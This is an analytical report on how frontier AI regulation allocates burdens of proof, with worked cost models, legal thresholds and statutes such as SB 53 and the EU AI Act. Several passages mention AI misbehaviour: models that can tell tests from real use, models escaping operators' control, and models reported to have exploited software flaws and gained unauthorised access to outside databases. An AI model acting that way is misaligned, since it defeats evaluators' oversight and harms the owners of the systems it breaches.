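# Burdens of Proof Between Free Release and Proof of Safety in Frontier AI Regulation

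## What a burden of proof is and the two ends of the range

A burden of proof is a rule about who must prove a claim and who loses if it isn't proved. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution, so they acquit a defendant whose guilt remains in doubt. Medicines regulators place it on a drug's maker, who must provide trial results before the drug can be sold. Frontier AI regulation concerns general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Developers and outside testers often cannot establish whether such a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would escape its operators' control, so the law has to work without that knowledge.

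Laws usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. For example, 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is convenient for people drafting rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

At one extreme, a developer could release any model until somebody proves that it does harm. At the other, the law could forbid release until the developer proves that the model is safe. Most proposals lie somewhere between, and they differ in more than how strict they are.

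### The four components of a burden

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to release it on 1 March. No one has established whether the model would enable a person with no laboratory training to make a dangerous pathogen. In the developer's trials, volunteers using the model sometimes did better than volunteers using a search engine, and sometimes did not.

The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. If the developer bears it, the developer must give the authority the trial results, favorable or not. If the authority bears it, officials have to run trials themselves, possibly without full access to the model, and the developer loses nothing by withholding evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing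 the evidence has to be, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt". The default is what happens, release or no release, if nobody meets the burden.

Suppose the authority's reviewers, after reading all the evidence, put the probability that a model's risk is under the legal limit at 70 per cent and the probability that it is over at 30 per cent. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, it wins when it must show that the model is more likely than not under the limit, but loses when the standard is 95 per cent. If the authority bears the burden, it cannot stop the release when it must show that the model is more likely than not over the limit. It can stop the release if it needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion and a court reads that as a 20 per cent chance. So this developer would do better under a rule that makes it prove safety at a moderate standard than under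 one that makes the government prove danger at a low standard.

Once all the evidence is in, a duty to prove safety at 95 per cent and a power to block at a 5 per cent chance of danger lead to nearly the same decisions. The allocation of the burden matters far more when evidence is missing. If nobody had run the trials, the reviewers would have no 70 per cent estimate, and the default would apply. A developer has little reason to pay for trials when the default is release, because the results could only hurt its case. If the default is no release, it has strong reason to pay for them, but also some reason to make them easy to pass.

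### The presumption of liberty

Liberal philosophers have long held that restriction needs a justification and freedom does not. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill wrote that, in matters of conduct, anyone who favours a restriction or prohibition must make the case for it, because the presumption is "in favour of freedom and impartiality". He compared this with a dispute over whether the siege of Troy took place, in which those who believe it did must offer proof and the doubters need only show that the proof is worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls among the more recent philosophers who agree. But Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, also wrote in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978) that few people would deny that preventing harm to others, or "the unreasonable risk of harm", is always a relevant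 reason for a prohibition, though some deny that it is a sufficient one.

*Liberty, Presumption of*, an encyclopedia entry on Libertarianism.org, bases the presumption on logic rather than on the value of freedom. A person who wants to act can never finish refuting possible objections, because an opponent can always raise another. The opponent needs only one good objection and can bring evidence for it, so on this reasoning the opponent should carry the burden of proof. One way to meet that burden is to show "enough probability" of significant harm to someone else. The entry doesn't specify how much is enough, and that question is most of the dispute over frontier models. The argument works against requiring a developer to rule out every conceivable harm. It is much weaker against requiring a developer to show that one named risk is below a stated limit, because the possible objections are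 then finite.

Randy Barnett, a professor of constitutional law at Georgetown University, turned the presumption into an instruction for judges in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004). Since the 1930s, he writes, American courts have presumed that economic legislation is valid, and they uphold a restriction if the legislature might have had good reasons for it, whether or not it did. The courts make exceptions, chiefly for rights listed in the Bill of Rights, such as free speech. Barnett would reverse the presumption for every exercise of liberty that does not violate other people's rights. The government could still regulate such conduct before any harm occurred, but only after showing that the regulation was necessary to prevent future violations of rights. If a developer challenged an approval rule for frontier models as an economic regulation, present doctrine as Barnett describes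 it would require the developer to persuade the court that the rule was invalid, while his proposal would require the government to persuade the court that it was necessary.

In technology policy the same position is called permissionless innovation. People may try new things without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer (2025), a fellow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended this position before a US House subcommittee in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He contrasted an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one, which in his view treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of a theoretical future crime. He credited American dominance in digital technology to decisions in the 1990s that spared the internet from licensing, and argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small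 firms. States could still punish harmful uses of AI afterwards under their general laws.

Thierer's position is near the free-release end of the range, but he wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and he allowed for federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. His argument from the internet is stronger for harms that a court can order a developer to compensate, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, than for an engineered pandemic, after which no developer could pay what it owed. A penalty imposed afterwards deters little if the developer would be bankrupt anyway.

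### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has put a presumption of this kind into a statute. The governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) into law on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). Under the act, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording follows strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. The natural reading is that the state has to produce the evidence and do the persuading, and that computing stays unrestricted if the state fails.

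The Montana Legislature defined government actions broadly enough to include a test or a permit, so a state rule against releasing frontier models before they pass a safety test would probably have to meet this standard. A rule that only required reporting might not have to, since the definition covers only measures that restrict the use of computing, although that reading is open to argument. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The legislature's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. They do not include catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, but the list is open, and a state lawyer could plausibly argue that preventing mass deaths belongs on it. It would be harder to show that the rule is "demonstrably necessary", because that takes evidence of danger, which the state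 lacks when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

The act's only safety duty is mild. Anyone who deploys certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but may do so after deployment. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut the system down. The act binds state and local government but leaves federal law untouched. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urged New Hampshire to become the second state with such a law. The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

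### Affirmative safety

The opposite position is that the developer should have to show that a model is safe, because the developer knows how it trained the model, has the staff and computers to study it, and profits from its release. Supporters of this position argue that the current approach rewards weak tests, since people tend to treat a model as safe when outside evaluators look for dangerous capabilities and find none.

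Wasil and colleagues (2024) turned this into a proposal in *Affirmative safety*. The regulator names categories of risk and sets a limit for each, and the developer must show that its development and deployment practices keep the risk below that limit. The illustrative limits range from a 1 in 1,000 chance of an economic shock that society has not prepared for to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. *Affirmative safety* does not specify whether these limits apply per model or per year, so a drafter would have to decide. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model, a hundred models a year could bring the total annual risk to about 1 in 1,000. The precedent is nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

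Under this proposal, a test that finds no problems is not enough to show that a model is safe. Wasil and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman's point about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that earlier flights without a catastrophe did not guarantee the safety of the next one when nobody fully understood the flaw. They therefore want regulators to ask for evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its outputs. Regulators would also consider evidence about the company, such as whether it can prevent theft of the model.

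The main objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so the requirement would in effect ban such models. If officials enforced it loosely to avoid a ban, critics expect they would accept either a dossier of thousands of pages that only the largest firms could afford to write, or proof of some narrow property with no bearing on catastrophe, such as that the model never prints a racial slur. Wasil and colleagues concede much of the premise that nobody knows how to prove safety. In 2024 they found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems, and no case in which research on models' internal mechanisms had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

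Defenders reply that they are asking for evidence, not certainty. A limit of 1 in 100,000 already accepts some risk, and a regulator could weigh arguments from the training process alongside test results. This answers the literal objection, but very small limits still require a great deal of evidence. If testers run n independent trials and see no failure, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, drawn fairly from what real misusers would try. The sample is no longer fair if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, and Wasil and colleagues noted early signs of this ability. Reactor engineers estimate small failure rates by combining known rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has such rates for the parts of a neural network.

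A regulator who insists on the number would therefore keep frontier models off the market until the science improves. One who settles for "we searched hard and found nothing" has mostly returned to the practice that Wasil and colleagues wanted to replace. The phrase "burden of proof" does not specify which standard between these two a regulator should apply.

### Why the harm principle does not settle the matter

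Both camps can appeal to the harm principle, Mill's doctrine that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill extended the principle to risk. He held that conduct posing "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public falls under morality or law rather than liberty. But he thought society can bear the inconvenience of "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom, when the conduct breaches no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the actor.

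A frontier model of unknown danger fits neither description well. Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a bridge that may be unsafe, others should warn him and let him go, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. That reasoning depends on the man bearing the risk himself. The people a released model might endanger have not chosen the risk, and the developer's motive for taking it does not justify exposing them to it.

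Yet restraint before release comes before anyone has suffered harm. Mill thought the state's preventive powers were far more open to abuse than its power to punish, because an official can portray almost any legitimate activity as making some crime easier. A principle that counts every increase in risk as harm would place no limit on the state, but one that counts only damage already done would prevent it from acting until after a catastrophe.

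One response is that people have a right only against high risks, such as a forced round of Russian roulette. This view handles catastrophic risks poorly. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident that kills one million people in a country of 300 million. Each resident's chance of dying is about 1 in 3 million, which is low, so a rule based on individual rights would allow the release. A rule based on total harm might well forbid it, because the expected number of deaths is 100.

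All of this assumes that somebody knows the probability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent in a 2023 interview that Wasil and colleagues cite, while Thierer speaks of theoretical harms. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, so an official cannot use it to decide whether to allow one model on 1 March. Two people who fully accept the harm principle can still disagree about that model because they disagree about whether the risk is definite. The principle gives a reason to restrain the developer, but it does not determine who must establish the facts that make the reason apply.

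### Five designs between the ends

Mill looked for a rule between a free market and a ban when he discussed the sale of poisons, which have both criminal and honest uses. He accepted warning labels but rejected requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, since this would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain. He preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that evidence would exist if a crime followed. Unlike the certificate, which would have made no sale the default, the register changes only who must produce evidence and when.

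Designs for frontier models make similar choices, and five of them recur.

| Design | How it works | Which component it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold-triggered burden | A burden applies only to models that pass a set mark, such as an amount of training compute or a test result. | None by itself. The mark selects the models, and the law must still state which component changes for them. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The law draws a conclusion from a trigger, for instance that a model is dangerous, unless the developer shows otherwise. | Persuasion, which passes to the developer. Production usually goes with it, because silence leaves the conclusion standing. |
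| Notification duty | The developer must tell an authority about a model, a plan or an incident. | Production. If the law adds a waiting period, the default also becomes no release until the period ends. |
| If-then commitment | If a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. | The default, which switches to no release when the capability appears and the safeguards are missing. |
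| Duty of care | The developer must take reasonable precautions against harm to others. | Formally none: an injured person usually still has to persuade a court. In practice it affects production, since a developer needs records of its precautions to defend itself. |

None of the five sets the standard of proof. A statute that presumes danger above some level of compute "unless the developer shows otherwise" could be close to a ban or a formality, depending on how much proof a court or agency demands.

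## Calculating who pays when the danger is unknown

One way to choose a standard of proof is to compare the total cost of uncertainty under each proposed rule. That cost has three parts: the losses when an official allows a dangerous model, the losses when an official blocks a safe one, and the expense of gathering evidence to tell dangerous models from safe ones. For each rule, the drafter multiplies the loss from each mistake by the chance of making it, adds the expense of the evidence, and records who bears each part.

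A hypothetical frontier model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the developer releases it, it will do $20 billion of harm. Holding it for three months costs $300 million in lost profits and lost benefits to users, but gives engineers time to remove the danger. The expected cost of free release is $400 million (2 per cent of $20 billion), so holding every such model is cheaper, even though 98 of every 100 are safe.

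### Why the threshold is seldom 50 per cent

In this example the two rules cost the same when the chance of danger is 1.5 per cent. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, worked out the general rule for officials who permit or forbid future conduct, as licensing boards do. If officials need less evidence to prohibit something, they stop more harmful acts, and each one saves the harm H minus the benefit B that the act would have brought. They also stop more harmless acts, and each of those costs B. If p is the chance that an act is harmful, the two effects balance when

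p(H − B) = (1 − p)B, which simplifies to p = B/H.

With a benefit B of $300 million and a harm H of $20 billion, the break-even probability of harm, p, is 1.5 per cent. A "more likely than not" standard would be right only if the harm were twice the benefit, here $600 million. Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, notes that nobody chooses surgery just by asking whether the patient is more likely ill than well. Likewise, a driving examiner should require more certainty about someone who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary driver.

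A criminal court punishes something already done, and its standard of proof matters mainly because people anticipate it when deciding how to act. A regulator considering a release is deciding what happens next. This difference answers part of Thierer's complaint that approval rules treat entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent. Still, a developer that expects long holds may never build the model, much as a drug company may drop research it doubts regulators will approve, and the $300 million figure does not include that loss. Kaplow also sees a case for demanding strong evidence in prosecutions where a government might use the law against its opponents. The same worry applies to officials who can block a product on slight evidence.

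### What a test is worth

Suppose a test costs $20 million, catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and that the regulator holds every model the test flags. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones, so the regulator holds 114 models and lets four dangerous ones through. The average cost per model is $20 million for the test, $34.2 million for delay (11.4 per cent of $300 million) and $80 million for harm to the public (0.4 per cent of $20 billion). The total is $134.2 million, less than half the cost of holding every model.

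The same sum works for any chance of danger. With p as a fraction and costs in millions of dollars:

- free release costs 20,000p
- a hold for all costs 300
- test-then-hold costs 20 + 300 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 20,000 × 0.2p, or 50 + 4,210p

Testing beats free release once p passes 50/15,790, about 0.32 per cent, and it beats holding every model until p reaches 250/4,210, about 5.9 per cent. Below that range danger is too rare to justify testing, and above it too many dangerous models pass the test.

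If the test catches only 50 per cent of dangerous models, the last formula becomes 50 + 10,120p. The cost when p is 2 per cent rises to $252.4 million, and the range of p in which testing is cheapest shrinks to between about 0.51 and 2.5 per cent.

Even with the better test, only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14 per cent, are dangerous. That is far above the 1.5 per cent at which a hold pays for itself. But if the regulator had to show that a model was more likely than not dangerous before holding it, the probability would have to exceed 50 per cent. The regulator could then never act on this test alone, and the $20 million would be wasted.

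The economist Talbot Page extended this reasoning to tests for toxic chemicals. In *A Generic View of Toxic Chemicals and Similar Risks* (1978), he described environmental risks with a small chance of catastrophe and fairly modest benefits, where wrongly clearing a substance can do far more harm than wrongly restricting it. *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Page, 1981) then combined what regulators already know, how well a test performs and the losses from each decision. Page wrote it while working at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had to find that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk before requiring tests, and that it "presents or will present" one before restricting it. The invented example supports a similar pair of standards. A 0.32 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify requiring the 80 per cent test, but only a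 chance above 5.9 per cent justifies a hold regardless of the test result.

A drafter also has to decide which of the test's errors to reduce. In *Regulating Toxic Substances*, Cranor (1993) observed that scientists call a substance toxic only when a false alarm is unlikely, because later research builds on what they accept, and that this caution lets more toxic substances pass as harmless. Suppose the developer's scientists tighten the test until it flags only 1 per cent of safe models, and it then catches 50 per cent of dangerous ones instead of 80. This saves about $26 million in needless delay but adds $120 million in harm. The total cost rises from $134.2 million to about $226 million, even though the stricter test looks more rigorous.

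Some tests are too weak to change the decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should move an official's beliefs. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one does so once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by only about 23 per cent. In the example, that lowers a 2 per cent chance of danger to about 1.55 per cent, so holding the model back would still carry a lower expected loss than releasing it.

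### Splitting the bill

The total does not show who pays it. Suppose a third of the cost of delay falls on the developer as lost profit and two-thirds on users who go without the model. Suppose also that the developer pays for the test but never compensates anyone for harm. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Rule | Developer | Users | Public harmed by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
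| Free release | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Hold for all | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Test that catches 80%, then hold | 31.4 | 22.8 | 80 | 134.2 |
| Test that catches 50%, then hold | 30.8 | 21.6 | 200 | 252.4 |

The developer does best under free release, which is the worst rule overall. If the law requires a test but lets the developer choose it, picking the weaker test saves the developer $0.6 million because it flags fewer models, but it costs the public $120 million. A rule that requires testing therefore needs to set a minimum standard for the test.

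The one-third share is invented, and the real split depends on the market. If a rival sells a close substitute, users lose little during the hold, and much of the developer's lost profit goes to the rival. That transfer does not belong in the $300 million. If the model does something no other product can, such as speeding up the search for a drug, most of the loss falls on users, some of whom may be patients.

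Users' losses also depend on how many years the drafter counts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving users, building stronger models and doing safety research. Under one policy that puts safety research first, users lose all of the value they would have had from the service over two years, but only 13 per cent over five. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Gan took the scenario's figures from forecasters' judgements, not measurements, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not establish its size.

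### Who should look for the evidence, and who would prefer not to

Courts often ask the party with cheaper access to evidence to produce it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains this as a way to save money. In its model, the party with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence favors that party, and the other side presents nothing. The expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore that party's cost of presenting the evidence multiplied by the chance that the evidence favors it.

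The developer of a frontier model should usually bear the burden of proof once the cost of finding out whether the model is dangerous is included. The formula leaves that cost out because Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence contains. Suppose the regulator would spend $60 million to show that a model is dangerous, and the developer $20 million to show that it is safe. With a 2 per cent chance of danger, the formula gives an expected cost of $1.2 million if the regulator bears the burden and $19.6 million if the developer does. The regulator's figure is lower because it would rarely have any evidence to present. But before anyone has tested the model, nobody knows what the evidence contains, and the regulator would have to spend $60 million on every model to find the few dangerous ones.

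In their model, a court can also treat a defendant's silence as an admission if it knows that the defendant has conclusive evidence and could cheaply present it. This holds whether the standard of proof is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The court cannot draw that inference against a developer that never ran the test, so a company that expects bad results has another reason not to test.

Wagner (2004) found this pattern in environmental law. Existing laws did not require companies to assess the harm they might be doing, and those that did assess it risked further regulation. When the stakes were high, companies also paid to discredit public research. This led to widespread ignorance about the harm. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, two decades after Congress passed the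 Toxic Substances Control Act.

In this invented example, running the better test costs the developer an expected $31.4 million, including its share of any delay. The test prevents $320 million of expected harm, but the developer saves only the share of that harm it would have had to pay for. It is financially better off skipping the test unless it expects to pay for at least a tenth of the harm, or about $2 billion if the worst happens. A small company with less than that to lose would skip the test even under a perfect liability system. If the law holds back every untested model, however, testing saves the developer $68.6 million.

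Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, would instead change liability rules so that companies must investigate what they have chosen not to know, as well as disclose what they know. A court that judges negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent could treat failure to run the $20 million test as negligence in itself. This might work for companies that can pay damages, but a drafter worried about the others has to require the test before release.

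### When waiting is worth its cost

So far, the benefit of a hold has come from repairing the model. A hold can also be worthwhile when no repair is possible, provided that somebody learns something during it. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, an idea that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, but an owner who waits may learn what the forest is worth and can still clear it later.

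Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publishing now would bring $2 billion in benefits and publishing in three months would bring $1.7 billion. The chance of danger is again 2 per cent and the harm $20 billion, but this time the wait only reveals whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of $1.6 billion and never publishing is worth nothing, so an official who compares only those two options would allow publication now. Waiting is worth 98 per cent of $1.7 billion, or $1.666 billion, because the official can still block the model if it proves dangerous. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting and publishing now, $66 million.

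That gain is small. If waiting exposes fewer than about 82 per cent of dangerous models, publishing at once is better, and if it reveals nothing, waiting wastes $300 million. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not development goes ahead. That assumption is reasonable for laboratory tests of a finished model, but less so for failures that appear only when millions of people use it.

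*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both as it expands a technology and as time passes. The firm cannot undo an expansion and may not fully account for harm to others, and the regulator does not know what the firm knows. In this model, the rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. For a frontier model, the regulator might allow 10,000 vetted users in the first month and a million in the third. This design suits a service that the developer runs on its own computers, but not published weights, because the regulator cannot limit their spread after release.

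Delay can also have irreversible consequences, for instance if a less careful rival takes the lead, and it may improve safety less than the example assumes. If a hold removes only part of the expected harm, holding every model is better than free release only when that part exceeds three-quarters. For test-then-hold, the threshold is just 17 per cent, because it delays far fewer models. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of safety research to meet a limit on monthly risk, and has 30 months before its permitted delay runs out. If the research were half as productive, the laboratory would need about 34 months and could not meet both limits.

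### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face the same choice when they decide whether to write a rule at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by a working group that California's governor commissioned, calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the International AI Safety Report. According to the California report, governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump suddenly.

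*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies. The invented example leaves out this harm. Its needless hold lasts only three months, but a badly written statute can last for decades. The harm is smaller if the statute has an expiry date or lets an agency revise its thresholds.

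Both reports favour rules that generate evidence, and the Carnegie report describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as doing this. The law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the job of checking. Like the $20 million test, but on a larger scale, this approach is attractive because information costs much less than either mistake. But it eases the dilemma only if the evidence arrives before the harm and someone has the power to act on it.

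Evidence from a catastrophe would come too late. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that nobody should want to learn first-hand what an AI disaster looks like. Lesser incidents can still help in estimating the risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were previously hypothetical. Such incidents should raise estimates of the risk from cyberattacks, but they have much less bearing on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

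Bommasani and colleagues also ask policymakers to count marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and other existing technology already make possible. If half of the 2 per cent risk would exist anyway, free release costs $200 million, less than holding every model. The 80 per cent test is still cheapest, at $92.1 million.

### Where the sum stops helping

The 2 per cent is the weakest number in the example. Licensing authorities can look up how often new drivers crash, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others expected societal-scale harm within months. Kaplow shows that such starting probabilities can greatly raise or lower the right threshold, so a regulator who refuses to estimate them still relies on an unstated figure.

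Using a range of estimates makes the uncertainty easier to handle. Someone who puts the danger at 0.5 per cent and someone who puts it at 5 per cent can both support test-then-hold with the better test, though they would disagree about what to do if only the weaker test were available. When opinions are further apart, a drafter can compare how badly each rule does if it is the wrong choice. Suppose the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent. At worst, free release costs $1.7 billion more than the best rule for that chance, a hold for all costs $298 million more, and test-then-hold with the better test costs $171 million more. This comparison favours testing without requiring agreement on the true chance, but someone still has to choose the two ends of the range.

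This calculation is harder to use when the possible harm is very large. If the harm is $20 trillion instead of $20 billion, a hold without a test pays for itself once the chance of danger passes 1.5 in 100,000, and no test or panel of experts can reliably distinguish that from one in a million. Page called such cases "zero-infinity" dilemmas because they multiply a probability near zero by a nearly unlimited loss. The product depends almost entirely on a guess, so an advocate of a hold can win by imagining a larger catastrophe, and an opponent can win by imagining that the delayed model would have cured cancer. Gan avoids putting a price on catastrophe by reporting its risk separately from the value of services. Legislators can also treat the risk separately by setting a limit on it first, but they then have to defend that limit on other grounds.

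The total also counts a dollar lost by a developer's shareholders the same as a dollar lost by the people the model harms. Under free release, the public bears $400 million of expected harm, while the developer keeps the profit from an earlier launch. Page accepted that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would have to include equity as well as expected cost. One way to include equity is to give some losses more weight. If the public's losses count twice as much as those of developers and users, the better test is still the best rule, but if they count more than about three times as much, a hold for all is preferable. Another way is to compensate the people harmed, though compensation can't help those who die.

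Some people object to adding up such losses. If officials value a life at $10 million, the $20 billion could stand for 2,000 deaths. The calculation then treats an expected eight deaths under test-then-hold as equal to $80 million of lost sales and convenience. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk without their consent will deny that any amount of convenience makes up for the exposure. But a right against every risk would forbid cars and most medicines, so this view also needs a limit on which risks count.

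Suppose the law first rules out any policy that leaves more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a dangerous model, then picks the cheapest of the rest. Free release exceeds that limit, and so does the test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, which leaves a 4 in 1,000 chance. Holding every model meets the limit but costs $300 million. To meet it for less, the developer would need a test that catches at least 95 per cent of dangerous models.

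## Choosing what triggers a burden

A trigger determines which models or companies face a burden. If it is too narrow, dangerous models go untested and the public bears the harm. A trigger that is too wide imposes testing expenses and delays on developers and users for models that were never likely to be dangerous.

In the earlier example of a $20 million test, testing a model with a 2 per cent chance of danger saves an expected $266 million compared with free release. Testing a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of danger loses about $34 million on balance, if delay and harm cost the same for both models. Testing eight of these lower-risk models therefore cancels the gain from testing one frontier model. A rule that requires only a short public report can have a much wider trigger, because each unnecessary report costs little.

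*California SB 53* (2025) provides a useful checklist for choosing a trigger. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's coverage, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A drafter also needs to know how a developer could avoid the trigger and how closely the trigger corresponds to danger.

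| Trigger | Cost to measure | When it is known | How a developer could avoid it | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low: arithmetic and records of chip use | Before training, as an estimate | Stop just under the line, or leave some computation out of the count | Includes large but harmless models and misses small, capable ones |
| Measured capability | High: skilled testers with access to the model | During or after training | Test weakly or not at all | Misses dangers nobody tested for, and includes models that do well on a test but could not cause the harm |
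| Revenue or spending | Low: company accounts | Spending from budgets, revenue once it comes in | Split the company or relabel the spending | Includes rich firms with modest models and misses small firms with dangerous ones |
| Designation by an authority | High: officials need evidence about each model | Usually after the model exists | Withhold information, or lobby | Misses whatever officials have not noticed, and may include firms they dislike |

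### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate most of a model's training compute in advance from two planned quantities:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

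6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

An initial training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in American laws. Suppose the developer then uses twice as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error against a score. California, New York and the main federal bill all count this extra 7.2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26 and puts the model above the American threshold too. But the developer could cut the reinforcement learning by 12 per cent, finish at 9.94 × 10^25, and stay under that threshold with nearly the same model.

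Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the same model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its initial training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several open questions. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and a law could count that computation or ignore it. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved point, so the repeated work might count once or twice. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, everyday operation might count as training.

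The developer that stopped at 9.94 × 10^25 operations would be back over the threshold if a state also counted even 10^24 operations spent on generating data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to differ on which computation counts, companies to aim just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with costly audits. A drafter could reduce the gaming by counting all computation that contributed to the model and requiring the developer to prove any claim that some computation did not contribute.

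Lawmakers and regulators must also decide how to treat a company that modifies somebody else's model. In its guidelines interpreting the AI Act, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25. The test in SB 53 is instead how much computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that lightly adapts a frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer.

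### The thresholds in the legal texts

The EU has two compute thresholds with different legal force. In guidelines that do not bind courts, the European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above this threshold may still be too specialised to count, and one below it may be general enough. The AI Act itself presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The duties below 10^25 mostly concern documentation and copyright, while those above it include evaluating models, reducing risks, reporting incidents and ensuring cybersecurity.

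American laws combine a compute threshold with company size. SB 53 applies to any developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

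New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), now uses the same two figures. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They exempt academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

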